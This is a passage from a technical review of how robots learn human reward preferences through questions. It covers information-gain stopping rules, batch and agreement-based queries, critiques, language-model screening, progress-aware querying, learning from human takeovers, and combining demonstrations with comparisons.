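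stop if the largest value of (information gain − cost) is below zero

The proof again uses diminishing returns. A list of questions provides at most the sum of the information each would provide if the robot asked it now. So if every question on the list costs more than it would provide now, the whole list also costs more than it provides. If at least one question is worth its cost, asking it does no harm on average.

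This reasoning covers lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance. A robot that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a drink-making robot believes that its user has a 70% chance of wanting tea and a 30% chance of wanting coffee, and is equally likely to want either drink hot or lukewarm. Users answer reliably about the drink they want and at random about the other. Asking which drink they want provides 0.88 bits, asking about the temperature of tea provides 0.70 bits, and asking about the temperature of coffee provides 0.30 bits. If the robot subtracts 0.9 bits for each question, it stops at once under the rule. But asking about the drink and then about the temperature of that drink provides 1.88 bits, which is more than the 1.8 bits subtracted. Stopping loses only 0.08 bits in this example, so the rule still looks like a reasonable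 approximation.

Setting the cost, which has to be in bits, is harder in practice. Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost that was lower when the options differed mainly in one feature, since such comparisons may be easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to set its overall level, finding the point where alignment with the true weights had stopped changing much over three consecutive questions. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped at nearly the best time in every task. A designer could not set the cost this way for real people, because nobody knows their true weights. The researchers did not test the rule in their user studies.

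### Asking questions in batches

Choosing one query at a time can keep the teacher waiting, because the robot has to draw new samples and search again for the best query after every answer. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh measured average waits of 36 seconds per query in a driving simulation and 146 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. They proposed choosing ten queries at once, which cut the time to about 3 seconds per query. Several people with similar preferences could also answer a batch in parallel.

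The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of batches. The one-at-a-time method searched over all possible motions, while the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs generated beforehand. The open-ended search also failed to find good queries in two of the tasks, which gave the fixed pool another advantage. *CRED* (2026) likewise describes generating high-scoring pairs as a major challenge for this kind of learning.

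The ten highest-scoring queries often make a poor batch because they are near-copies of one another, and once the teacher has answered one, the rest add little. Finding the best batch exactly is impractical because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh therefore looked for fast methods that balance informativeness with variety.

One of them, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries on the shortlist and drops the less informative one until ten remain. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For a batch of two queries, the value of the batch is proportional to:

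g₁² × g₂² × (1 − s²)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the information gains of the queries, and s is their similarity, from near 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. Two queries with information gains of 0.7 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 get a value of 0.023. Replacing one of them with a query that has a gain of only 0.5 bits but a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the value to 0.121, about five times as much. For larger batches, the value is the determinant of a matrix built from the same quantities. The robot builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the query that increases the determinant most.

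The researchers compared the methods on five simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, who never made mistakes. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth, landing a lunar lander. Taking the highest-scoring queries was the worst method overall. Larger batches save computing time but require more questions, because the robot cannot use the answers to earlier questions in the same batch.

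Ten people with no experience of the simulations also taught the driving and tossing tasks, answering 150 questions for each. The robot drove sensibly after about 70 answers and tossed reasonably after about 100. It also learned individual differences. One person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near-misses. This study used successive elimination with volume removal instead of information gain. It shows that batches can work with inexperienced people, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether batches save them effort.

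### Learning only what changes behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, but Ellis and colleagues point out that some of it has no effect on the robot's behaviour. A feature may also matter for only a few trajectories, or matter where the robot learns but not where it will work.

For example, suppose the robot considers four sets of weights equally likely and the teacher always answers correctly. The first three sets lead to the same route for the mug, and the fourth leads to a different one. One query separates the first two sets from the last two, which provides 1 bit. Another separates the fourth set from the other three, which provides 0.81 bits. A robot that maximizes information gain chooses the first query, but if the answer points to the last two sets, it still won't know which route to take. The second query would identify the route whatever the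 answer.

Ellis and colleagues replace information gain with a measure of agreement. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that is high when two sets of weights lead to similar behaviour. The robot then picks the query after which two random samples from its updated belief should agree most:

score = Σ_q [average over w and w′ of P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / p(q)

Let's say f is 1 when two sets of weights give the same route and 0 otherwise. In the example, the query that determines the route then scores 1 and the other scores 0.75. The robot can compute these scores from the samples it already has, without drawing new ones for each possible answer. One particular choice of f gives information gain.

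The researchers tried three versions of f. One compares the answers that two rewards predict, one compares how they rank a set of trajectories, and one uses an existing measure of distance between reward functions. They simulated the teachers, whose answers matched their true rewards about 95% of the time. In one experiment, the robot learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. It asked its questions using one model of robot arm but had to apply the reward to another. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures of success. Agreement-based queries also performed best in a synthetic task with 15 features and in a test that applied a reward for writing quality, learned from online posts about pets, to posts about philosophy. The largest improvement was 85%.

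The argument is convincing, and it fits the earlier finding that alignment is a poor guide to behaviour. But the tests favoured the new approach. Each involved a move to a different setting, and the designer supplied sample trajectories or queries for that setting to the new approach but not to information gain. The benefit will probably be smaller for a robot that learns and works in the same kitchen. No people answered the questions in these experiments, so the results don't show whether people find agreement-based queries as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain.

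### Where information gain falls short

Choosing questions by information gain can also make a robot look as though it isn't improving, as Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving through Interaction*. The robot is most uncertain about the answer when its current estimate gives all the options the same reward. Among such options, the easiest to tell apart tend to have rewards near zero when the reward is a weighted sum. So the teacher keeps seeing mediocre motions even as the estimate approaches the teacher's true weights and the robot becomes able to produce a good one.

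An alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on an optimisation method that samples candidate motions around a centre and shifts that centre towards the ones the user ranks highly. The options therefore improve over time, but many look alike. To avoid this, CMA-ES-IG sorts the samples into groups and shows the user one typical motion from each.

They tested both approaches on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four options 30 times. The table gives the average alignment with the true weights over the 30 rounds and the time needed to choose each query.

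| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Time, information gain | Time, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.4 s | 0.004 s |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.8 s | 0.004 s |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 2.3 s | 0.004 s |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 6.3 s | 0.005 s |

Information gain learned the weights better than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but worse with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG showed users better options at every size. Information gain is a sensible choice for the mug task, which has four features, if accuracy is the only goal. It is less suitable for a robot that learns its own features from data, since it may have dozens of them. Whether visible progress is worth a small loss of accuracy depends on the teacher's patience, which can't be measured with simulated users. Dennler and colleagues also had people teach real robots, and report that non-experts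 preferred CMA-ES-IG.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to information gain, reporting cases where it did worse than random questions. The paper studies assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where the robot cannot know in advance how a control setting will affect a particular person. The robot has to learn at once both what each setting does to the person's body and which of those outcomes the person prefers. For each question, the person tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes.

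The Boundary Lookahead method first picks 32 settings where the robot cannot yet predict whether the person would prefer the new setting to the current one. For each candidate question, it calculates how either answer would change both of the robot's models. It then chooses the question that should most reduce the uncertainty across those 32 settings. Information gain instead evaluates only the question itself and treats the predicted outcome of the new setting as correct.

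Park and Collins simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes, with noise in the movements, the measurements and the answers. To get its error rate down to 10% when predicting the users' preferences in a test set of easy and hard comparisons, the robot needed 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain or 413 chosen by Boundary Lookahead. Boundary Lookahead therefore needed 545 fewer questions than random choice, which saves about 18 hours of a person's time.

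However, information gain did not always beat random selection. On the easiest test comparisons, where one outcome was clearly better, it needed more questions than random selection did, while Boundary Lookahead kept its lead. Information gain helped when there were few outcomes to learn about, but did worse than random selection at the largest number tested. Park and Collins suggest that it favors regions with little data, where the robot's candidate rewards differ only because each extrapolates differently. Questions about those regions score highly but may reveal little about the comparisons that matter elsewhere.

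This result only partly applies to a robot arm that plans its own motions. Such a robot can calculate the features of a route before showing it, so it does not have the uncertainty about outcomes that Boundary Lookahead is designed to handle. The weakness when there are many dimensions is more likely to apply, since Dennler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where the robot had exact values for the features.

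Even the best method needed 413 questions, which would take almost 14 hours to answer, far more than most people would accept. Much of that effort went into distinguishing options with similar rewards. When the test included only comparisons with a moderate or large difference in reward, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions. Better questions also could not make up for an unsuitable reward model. When the model was a weighted sum instead of a more flexible reward, the error never fell to 10%.

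Park and Collins have not yet tried the method with people. In their simulations, the choice of questions affected the robot's predictions more than its final behaviour. After 1,000 questions, the robot found about equally good settings with information gain and Boundary Lookahead when every setting was available. Boundary Lookahead did better only when new restrictions ruled out some settings and the robot had to choose again without asking more questions.

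## Other things a robot can ask for, and when it should interrupt

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that asks only for comparisons may need many of them. It can also ask for other kinds of input, which differ in how much information they provide and how hard they are for a person to give.

| The robot asks for | What the teacher does | What the robot learns | Main cost |
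|---|---|---|---|
| The action in one state | Names the right action at a frozen moment | What to do there | Hard to judge out of context |
| A verdict on a whole motion | Says whether it was correct | Another good example, or that something went wrong | A "no" doesn't show which part failed |
| A critique | Marks where the motion turns good or bad | A label for every step | Watching the motion closely |
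| A feature's relevance | Says whether, for example, height matters | Whether a weight is zero | The teacher has to understand the feature |
| A fresh demonstration | Does the task from a start the robot chose | A full example of an unfamiliar case | Physical effort |
| A takeover | Takes control while the robot is failing | A way out of states the policy handles badly | Someone has to be available |

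### What people ask when they are the learners

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, explain why asking a person for a single action rarely suits a robot arm. Such questions work when the robot has a short list of actions that a person can name, but an arm moves continuously, and nobody can state the right motor commands for a given posture. Cakmak and Thomaz instead considered having the robot ask people to judge a movement, give a demonstration, or answer questions about features of the task.

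Twelve people took the robot's place in a study of which of these questions come naturally. Each person watched two videos of an abstract task, such as lowering a yellow block over a blue bin, which stood in for salting food. They then asked at least three questions and performed the task in a new arrangement. Participants asked an average of 41 questions over four tasks, which took about 25 minutes. About 82% of the questions were about features, 14% were requests for a verdict and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Most of the feature questions were about whether a feature mattered, whether it had to have a certain value or whether it could have another one. Only 10% were open questions about which values were allowed.

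The design probably favoured feature questions. Participants could replay the videos, so they had little need for another demonstration, and the experimenter did not answer questions about what a task was for.

In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot called Simon and judged its questions. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, reported that 72% of participants thought feature questions were the smartest. But participants found verdicts easiest to give, so a question that makes a robot seem smart isn't necessarily the easiest to answer.

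A feature question can settle in one answer what might otherwise take several comparisons. If the teacher says that the laptop doesn't matter, the robot can set the weight on that feature to zero. But if the laptop and the person both matter, the robot still has to find out which matters more, and comparisons are better for that. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses both feature questions and comparisons. *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, by Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, lets users themselves select the features relevant to recognising the objects in a task.

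All of this requires features that people understand. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot can use its body to refer to features with obscure names. For example, it could raise and lower the mug while asking whether the height matters. People often did something similar, and 62% of their questions involved interacting with the objects in front of them.

### Critiques of a motion

A critique avoids the ambiguity of a bare "wrong" because the teacher shows which part of the motion was wrong. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the robot shows one trajectory, and the teacher divides it into good and bad segments. Trajectories of eight steps needed two dividing marks on average, and each gave the robot eight labels. The teacher doesn't have to be in the room or know how to operate the arm, so a home robot that got stuck could send its motion to a call centre for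 a critique.

The robot interprets each label with a version of the choice model:

P(good) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′))

P(bad) = 1 − P(good)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The sum covers every action a′ available in that state, and α is the teacher's assumed reliability. Suppose P(good) for some action is 0.7 under one candidate reward and 0.1 under another. If the teacher marks the action as good, the odds shift by a factor of seven towards the first reward, but a "bad" label shifts them by only a factor of three towards the second. A "bad" label is often weaker evidence because most states have more poor actions than good ones.

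To choose what to show, the robot samples reward functions from its belief and plans the best motion for each. It then shows the motion whose labels should change its belief most. Each candidate pursues a single aim, so it should be easier to judge than a motion assembled step by step to be informative, which might just swing back and forth.

Cui and Niekum tested this in simulation, on a task of placing an object on a table and on grids of 64 squares with up to 48 features. They compared it with showing random trajectories and with an earlier method that asks for the best action in the states where the robot is least sure. On the grids, asking for actions worked better at first, since a demonstrated action gives the robot more information than a label does. After 12 rounds, critiques worked nearly as well, and the robot learned more from them per unit of the teacher's effort.

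However, the effort calculation counts placing one mark as the same amount of work as demonstrating one action. Finding the exact point where a motion goes wrong may well take longer, and only a test with people could show whether it does. The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the best action in every state. When the researchers corrupted up to 40% of its labels, the robot learned less well, although lowering α recovered part of the loss.

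### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Someone who has answered a dozen questions will want to know whether the robot is learning. They can get clues from its questions, but these can mislead if the robot chooses questions only for their information gain.

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned to stack them but doesn't know how high to carry them. The most informative question asks the teacher to compare a path that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and so fails to stack them. The robot learns about height from the answer, but to the teacher it still seems unsure where the dishes go.

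At the other extreme, both paths could stack the dishes, with one rising on the way and the other descending. The teacher would see that only the height is in doubt, but the robot would learn nothing from the answer because both paths have the same average height. A good compromise is to show one path that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to the stack.

To find such compromises, Habibian and colleagues add a second objective to information gain:

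score = information gain + λ × (teacher's belief in what the robot has really learned)

The number λ sets how much the second objective counts. The robot can't observe the teacher's belief, so it uses a model of what people infer from questions. It summarises its own learning as the average and spread of each feature across the motions it might now perform. For the dishes, the distance from the stack might have an average and spread of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The model assumes that people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned. A question showing two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches the summary exactly. If the higher path misses the stack, the question no longer matches, and the teacher should infer that the robot is unsure about stacking. As the robot learns, information gain shrinks and the second objective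 dominates, so later questions look increasingly like the finished behaviour.

The researchers first checked the model in an online survey, where 50 people watched sets of three questions, chosen only to be revealing, and rated on a five-point scale how well the robot understood each of three preferences. When the robot was unsure only about height, they rated its grasp of the other two preferences 1.4 and 2.0 points higher. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied two uncertain features at once and those that varied one at a time.

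Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm three tasks, answering eight questions from each method for each task. They rated the experience on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Information gain only | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were easy to answer | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| The robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.7 | 5.0 |
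| The final behaviour matched my preferences | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The difference in final behaviour could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The study had only ten people, so it doesn't prove that the two methods learn equally well, though it gives no sign that revealing questions slow the robot down.

In a follow-up, ten new people could stop teaching the dish task whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six questions when the robot used both objectives, but when it used information gain alone, they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this when the robot used both objectives but not when it used information gain alone.

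A robot that shows its progress can therefore save a teacher's time even if it learns no faster. However, the groups were small, the participants were young, and some were unsure how to answer when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

### Using a language model to screen questions

Teachers can also tell the robot in words what they want and which questions are too hard. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use a large language model to turn such remarks into better questions. They tested the system on choosing car routes and on household tasks in a simple grid world. The reward is a weighted sum of named concepts, such as safety and scenery, and learning proceeds as follows:

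1. The teacher describes the preference in ordinary language. The language model proposes several sets of weights that fit, and the belief starts out highest near them.
2. The system ranks pairs of trajectories by how uncertain the answer is.
3. The language model reads the teacher's earlier remarks about difficult questions. It goes down the top of the ranking until it finds a pair that it judges the teacher can answer. If it finds none, the system uses the top pair.
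4. The teacher picks a trajectory and can add an explanation. The system updates its belief using both.

In the route task, the screening in step 3 raised the share of questions that simulated teachers could answer from 43% to 58%, but they could have answered about 64% of randomly chosen questions. This is partly because the ranking scores questions highest when the teacher would be torn between the options, whatever the teacher's weights. Information gain avoids such questions, so screening might help less in a system that already uses information gain. Mahmud and colleagues did not test that combination.

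Screening works only if the language model is good enough at recognising hard questions. Suppose a share p of the ranked questions is answerable, and the model accepts a share Y₁ of the answerable ones and rejects a share Y₀ of the others. If it can search far enough down the ranking, the share of its chosen questions that the teacher can answer is:

pY₁ / (pY₁ + (1 − p)(1 − Y₀))

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best overall of the five models tested, had Y₁ = 0.72 and Y₀ = 0.62 on routes. With p = 0.43, the formula gives 59%, close to the measured 58%. Screening improves on p only when Y₀ and Y₁ add up to more than 1. For Mistral 7B, a small model, the sum was only 0.95, so its screening would have done slightly worse than p. In the household task, even Gemini's screening gained only two or three extra answers over 30 questions, because teachers could answer only about 20% of the ranked questions.

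The initial description improved predictions in the household task. After five answers, the system using Mistral 7B predicted 92% of unseen preferences correctly, compared with 82% for a method that used no language. But a language model can also mislead the robot. GPT-4o mini badly misinterpreted some instructions, and the resulting behaviour scored 3.90 points worse than the ideal, compared with 1.40 points worse without language.

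All the teachers were simulated. Their instructions came from templates, and they declined to answer whenever the two concepts they cared about most were too similar in both trajectories. Real people find questions hard for many other reasons, and their explanations may not help a language model predict which question they will find hard next.

### When a working robot should ask for help

So far, the teacher has set time aside to answer questions, but a robot that is already at work has to decide whether to interrupt. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), participants found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But Cakmak and Thomaz note that people don't enjoy a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore ones they consider bad.

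Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking only when learning stops going well. Their rule, SPARQ, is for a robot that learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The robot asks what to do when all three of these conditions hold:

- its performance has fallen by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps,
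- it has questions left in its budget, and
- enough steps have passed since its last question.

The teacher's action then replaces the robot's own for that step, and the robot loses a little reward for asking. The researchers compared SPARQ with three simpler policies on a simulated arm that learned over 50,000 steps to pick up a cube, with a program acting as the teacher.

| When the robot asked | Final success | Share of question budget used | Questions per success |
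|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| Under SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |

SPARQ and random asking both matched constant asking with half the questions. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simple task, in which the robot observed only the cube's position on the table, so help was about equally useful at any moment. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and avoided bursts of questions that could tire a person. Still, the final results give no reason to prefer SPARQ. They also show little about how it copes with a tight limit on questions, since no policy used much more than a quarter of those available. A proper test of SPARQ would need a harder task, in which badly timed questions are wasted.

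### When people step in by themselves

A person watching the robot can also take over without waiting for a question. To study this, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026, *Q-OIL*) recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks.

Simulated supervisors in earlier research often step in as soon as the robot takes a poor action. Real people instead took over when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not they took over at that moment. People therefore interrupt for much the same reason that a robot running SPARQ asks for help.

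The researchers turned this finding into a model of when people intervene. In the model, a takeover becomes more likely when the robot's prospects have worsened by more than a threshold over the last nine steps. On recordings the researchers had held back, the model caught 61% of takeovers, while a rule based on poor actions caught 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, so it still approximates human judgement only crudely. Even so, when the researchers ranked six learning methods by final success, they got the same ranking with supervisors simulated by the model as with four real people.

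The recordings also show that people's corrections are imperfect. After a typical corrective action, reaching the goal would take 3.2 times as long as after the best possible action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot farther from success than when they took over. These people had experience with remote control, so beginners would probably do worse.

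A robot that copies corrections will therefore copy many poor actions. Q-OIL instead treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot learns from the task's reward and gets a small bonus for the actions a person takes during a takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence.

The bonus could easily backfire. In reinforcement learning, a network called a critic estimates the future reward of each action, partly from its own estimate for the next step. With a single critic, a bonus of 0.1 at a takeover could add up to 0.099 to the value of the step before and 0.098 to the one before that. The robot would come to value the mistakes that made the person step in. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics towards different targets:

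task critic: task reward + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next step)

optimistic critic: task reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's estimate for the next step)

The discount γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics use the task critic to estimate future rewards, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. The policy also learns to imitate corrections, with a weight of 0.1.

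The table separates results with simulated supervisors from those with people. For the last two tasks, training started from a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The baseline for these two tasks is ordinary reinforcement learning that also imitates corrections.

| Test | Supervisor | Result for Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks | Simulated | Higher success than the other methods |
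| Two simulated tasks | Four people | Higher success than the other methods, with fewer interventions |
| Three tasks on a real arm | One person | 10–50% higher success, with almost 30% less human effort |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, two real arms | A person | 50% success, against 0% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, two real arms | A person | 70% success, against 30% |

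The backpack result is more convincing than the coffee result because it comes from 30 trials and the robot needed 17 takeovers during training instead of 36. The coffee result comes from only ten trials, so luck could explain much of the gap.

The test most relevant to inexperienced teachers varied the quality of simulated corrections. Q-OIL did about as well as methods that copy the corrections when those were perfect, and outperformed them most when the corrections were worst. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown the same result with beginners.

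Counting takeovers also understates the time supervision takes. In the backpack task, the person controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps but had to watch the rest in case it got stuck. A robot that called for help when its progress stalled could spare the person from watching, but it would need a reliable measure of that progress. SPARQ could use the distance to the cube. Teegavarapu and colleagues used policies they had already trained to do each task, which a robot learning something new would not have.

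## Using questions to repair what demonstrations left out

The teacher has often demonstrated the task before the robot asks its first question. These demonstrations are a good starting point because each one usually provides far more information than a single answer, but they can mislead the robot about anything the teacher neglected. The robot therefore needs to keep what it learned correctly from the demonstrations and use its questions to replace the rest.

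### Starting the belief from demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). The method uses demonstrations to form the robot's initial belief about the teacher's reward weights, then refines that belief with preference queries. They note that a robot using only comparisons takes a long time to find the rough region where the weights lie, but learns quickly once it gets there. A demonstration can point to that region at the start, even if it is too imprecise to settle the details.

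DemPref treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the arm could have followed, with the same kind of exponential model as for comparisons. In the notation of Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further in their 2020 paper on diverse sources of feedback, L demonstrations and n answers give:

belief in w ∝ prior × exp(β_D × w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)]) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w)

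The number β_D is the teacher's assumed reliability when demonstrating. It is separate from the reliability of the answers, so the robot can trust a person's choices more than their control of the arm. The middle factor favours weights that point in the same direction as the features of the demonstrated routes. (The formula treats the term that makes the probabilities of all trajectories add up to one as the same for every w, which is a simplification.)

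Palan and colleagues compared learning from queries alone with learning from queries and demonstrations, using simulated driving, a lunar lander and a Fetch arm reaching for a goal. With one demonstration and ten queries, the robot's estimate of the reward weights aligned with the true weights as well as it did after 30 queries alone in driving, 35 on the lander and 20 on the arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one on the lander and, early on, in driving, but worse on the arm. The researchers argue that good demonstrations are harder to produce on an arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the robot's belief further from the true weights.

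They then asked 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics, to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants then watched the arm use what it had learned to do the task in a slightly different setting. They judged that the arm did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

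The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. In several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test settings the block stood closer to the arm. Palan and colleagues acknowledge that more varied demonstrations might have prevented this. The study had no group that answered comparisons without giving a demonstration, so the evidence that demonstrations speed up learning from the questions comes only from simulation.

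Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, although many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each query, and one had trouble understanding the queries and wanted the robot to explain. DemPref chose these queries by volume removal, which tends to produce confusing pairs, but even a well-chosen pair can leave a person unsure what to look at.

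Palan and colleagues also proposed a way to limit the damage from a poor demonstration. The robot includes the demonstration in its first query alongside two new trajectories, and the teacher ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory then takes the demonstration's place in the next query. In simulated driving that started from a poor demonstration, this variant needed ten queries to reach a result that took the ordinary version well over 25. The ordinary version needed about 20 when it started from a good demonstration. The user study did not include this variant.

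### Whether demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. The argument has three steps:

1. The total information equals what the demonstrations provide plus what the answers add to it.
2. The demonstrations provide the same amount whenever the teacher gives them, because the robot does not choose them.
3. The answers add more if the robot has already seen the demonstrations when it chooses its questions.

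The third step is certain for a single question but less certain for a series, because choosing the best question each time does not always produce the best series. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first consistently improved alignment in four tasks, but only slightly. The simulated demonstration was also the best trajectory available, with none of the errors a person would make.

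A deeper problem is that the proof measures information by the robot's own model of the teacher. If that model is wrong, a demonstration can make the robot more certain without making it more accurate. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues examined this in simulated grid worlds in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). When the teacher made many mistakes, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even if the teacher was equally reliable at both by the model's measure. Demonstrations were more informative only when the teacher was more reliable. They conclude that starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is not a good enough general rule.

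They recommend measuring the teacher's reliability instead. In their experiments, a person first gives feedback for a few rewards that the robot already knows, and the robot finds the value of β, the reliability parameter, that best explains this feedback. Without a good estimate, guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. If the teacher makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices for any β, but when they make a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

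### How neglect wastes questions

Suppose a teacher cares equally about keeping the mug away from the laptop and from the person, so the weights are (0.71, 0.71), but thinks only about the person while demonstrating. The ten demonstrated routes pass the person with three units more clearance than a typical route. Their clearance from the laptop varies widely, but its average is typical. At first, the robot considers this teacher as likely as one with weights (0, 1), who doesn't care about the laptop.

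With β_D = 0.2, the demonstrations raise the robot's belief in (0, 1), under which the teacher is indifferent to the laptop, from 50% to 85%. The robot then asks the teacher to choose between two routes that differ only in that one passes two units farther from the laptop. The true teacher picks the wider route 80% of the time, while an indifferent teacher would pick at random. After four answers in favour of the wider route, the robot is only 54% sure that the laptop matters. It would be 87% sure if it had ignored the demonstrations. The robot may not ask these questions at all, because the first has an information gain of 0.04 bits, compared with 0.08 bits from an even start.

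Lowering β_D helps, but it also discards useful evidence. At 0.02, the value that Bıyık and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the belief in (0, 1) rises only to 54%, and the robot learns very little about distance from the person, which the teacher demonstrated well. Because β_D is a single number, it cannot describe a teacher who is careful about one feature and careless about another, so the robot needs to know which features the demonstrations covered.

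### Sorting the features

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, their paper at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Merker and colleagues identify neglected features by their scatter, since a feature that the teacher watches varies much less between demonstrations. The sorting works as follows:

1. A large language model judges, for each feature, whether ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome in the task. The robot sets aside features that fail this test, such as the distance from an apple on the table.
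2. The robot calculates the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for teachers who attend to the feature and one for teachers who ignore it.
4. It calculates how well every possible set of neglected features explains all the variances together, and picks the most probable set.

The reference distributions are needed because features have different scales, so a spread that is large for one may be normal for another. Merker and colleagues built them by simulating teachers who attended to every possible combination of features. They repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each teacher and recorded the variance.

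For step 4, suppose the laptop's variance is eight times as likely if the teacher ignored it, while the tilt's variance is five times as likely if the teacher attended to it. If the robot initially considers all the sets equally likely, the explanation "only the laptop was neglected" is then eight times as probable as "nothing was neglected" and five times as probable as "both were". Multiplying the ratios assumes that the variances are independent, but real features are often correlated. For example, moving the mug away from the laptop may bring it closer to the person.

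Variance alone cannot show whether a teacher overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it, so the robot relies on the language model's judgment of what a typical person would want. That judgment could be wrong for an unusual teacher. Someone who doesn't mind how close the mug comes to an old laptop would have to answer a few unnecessary questions. The error would be worse for someone with a special reason to protect the apple, because the robot would have ruled out that preference. Merker and colleagues suggest asking the teacher directly whether an uncertain feature matters, but have not tested this.

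### Asking the teacher to try again

In the conference paper, the robot uses the sorting to request more demonstrations. It names the neglected feature and asks the teacher to focus on it. It then gives that feature a high attention coefficient in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: after the feature was named, after a request with no guidance, and after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far. The researchers scored the learned reward on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best test trajectory. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average, while the score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which feature it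 had learned incorrectly.

The improvement was small and depended on the coefficients. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even after it had named the feature. When it used the special coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations, and there is less evidence that the demonstrations themselves were better.

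Some people also misunderstood the request. When they heard that the robot was unsure about distance from the laptop, some showed it how to work at a safe distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload, and only five of the 12 people preferred it. The method also asks people to demonstrate what they had trouble demonstrating the first time.

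### Repairing the belief before asking

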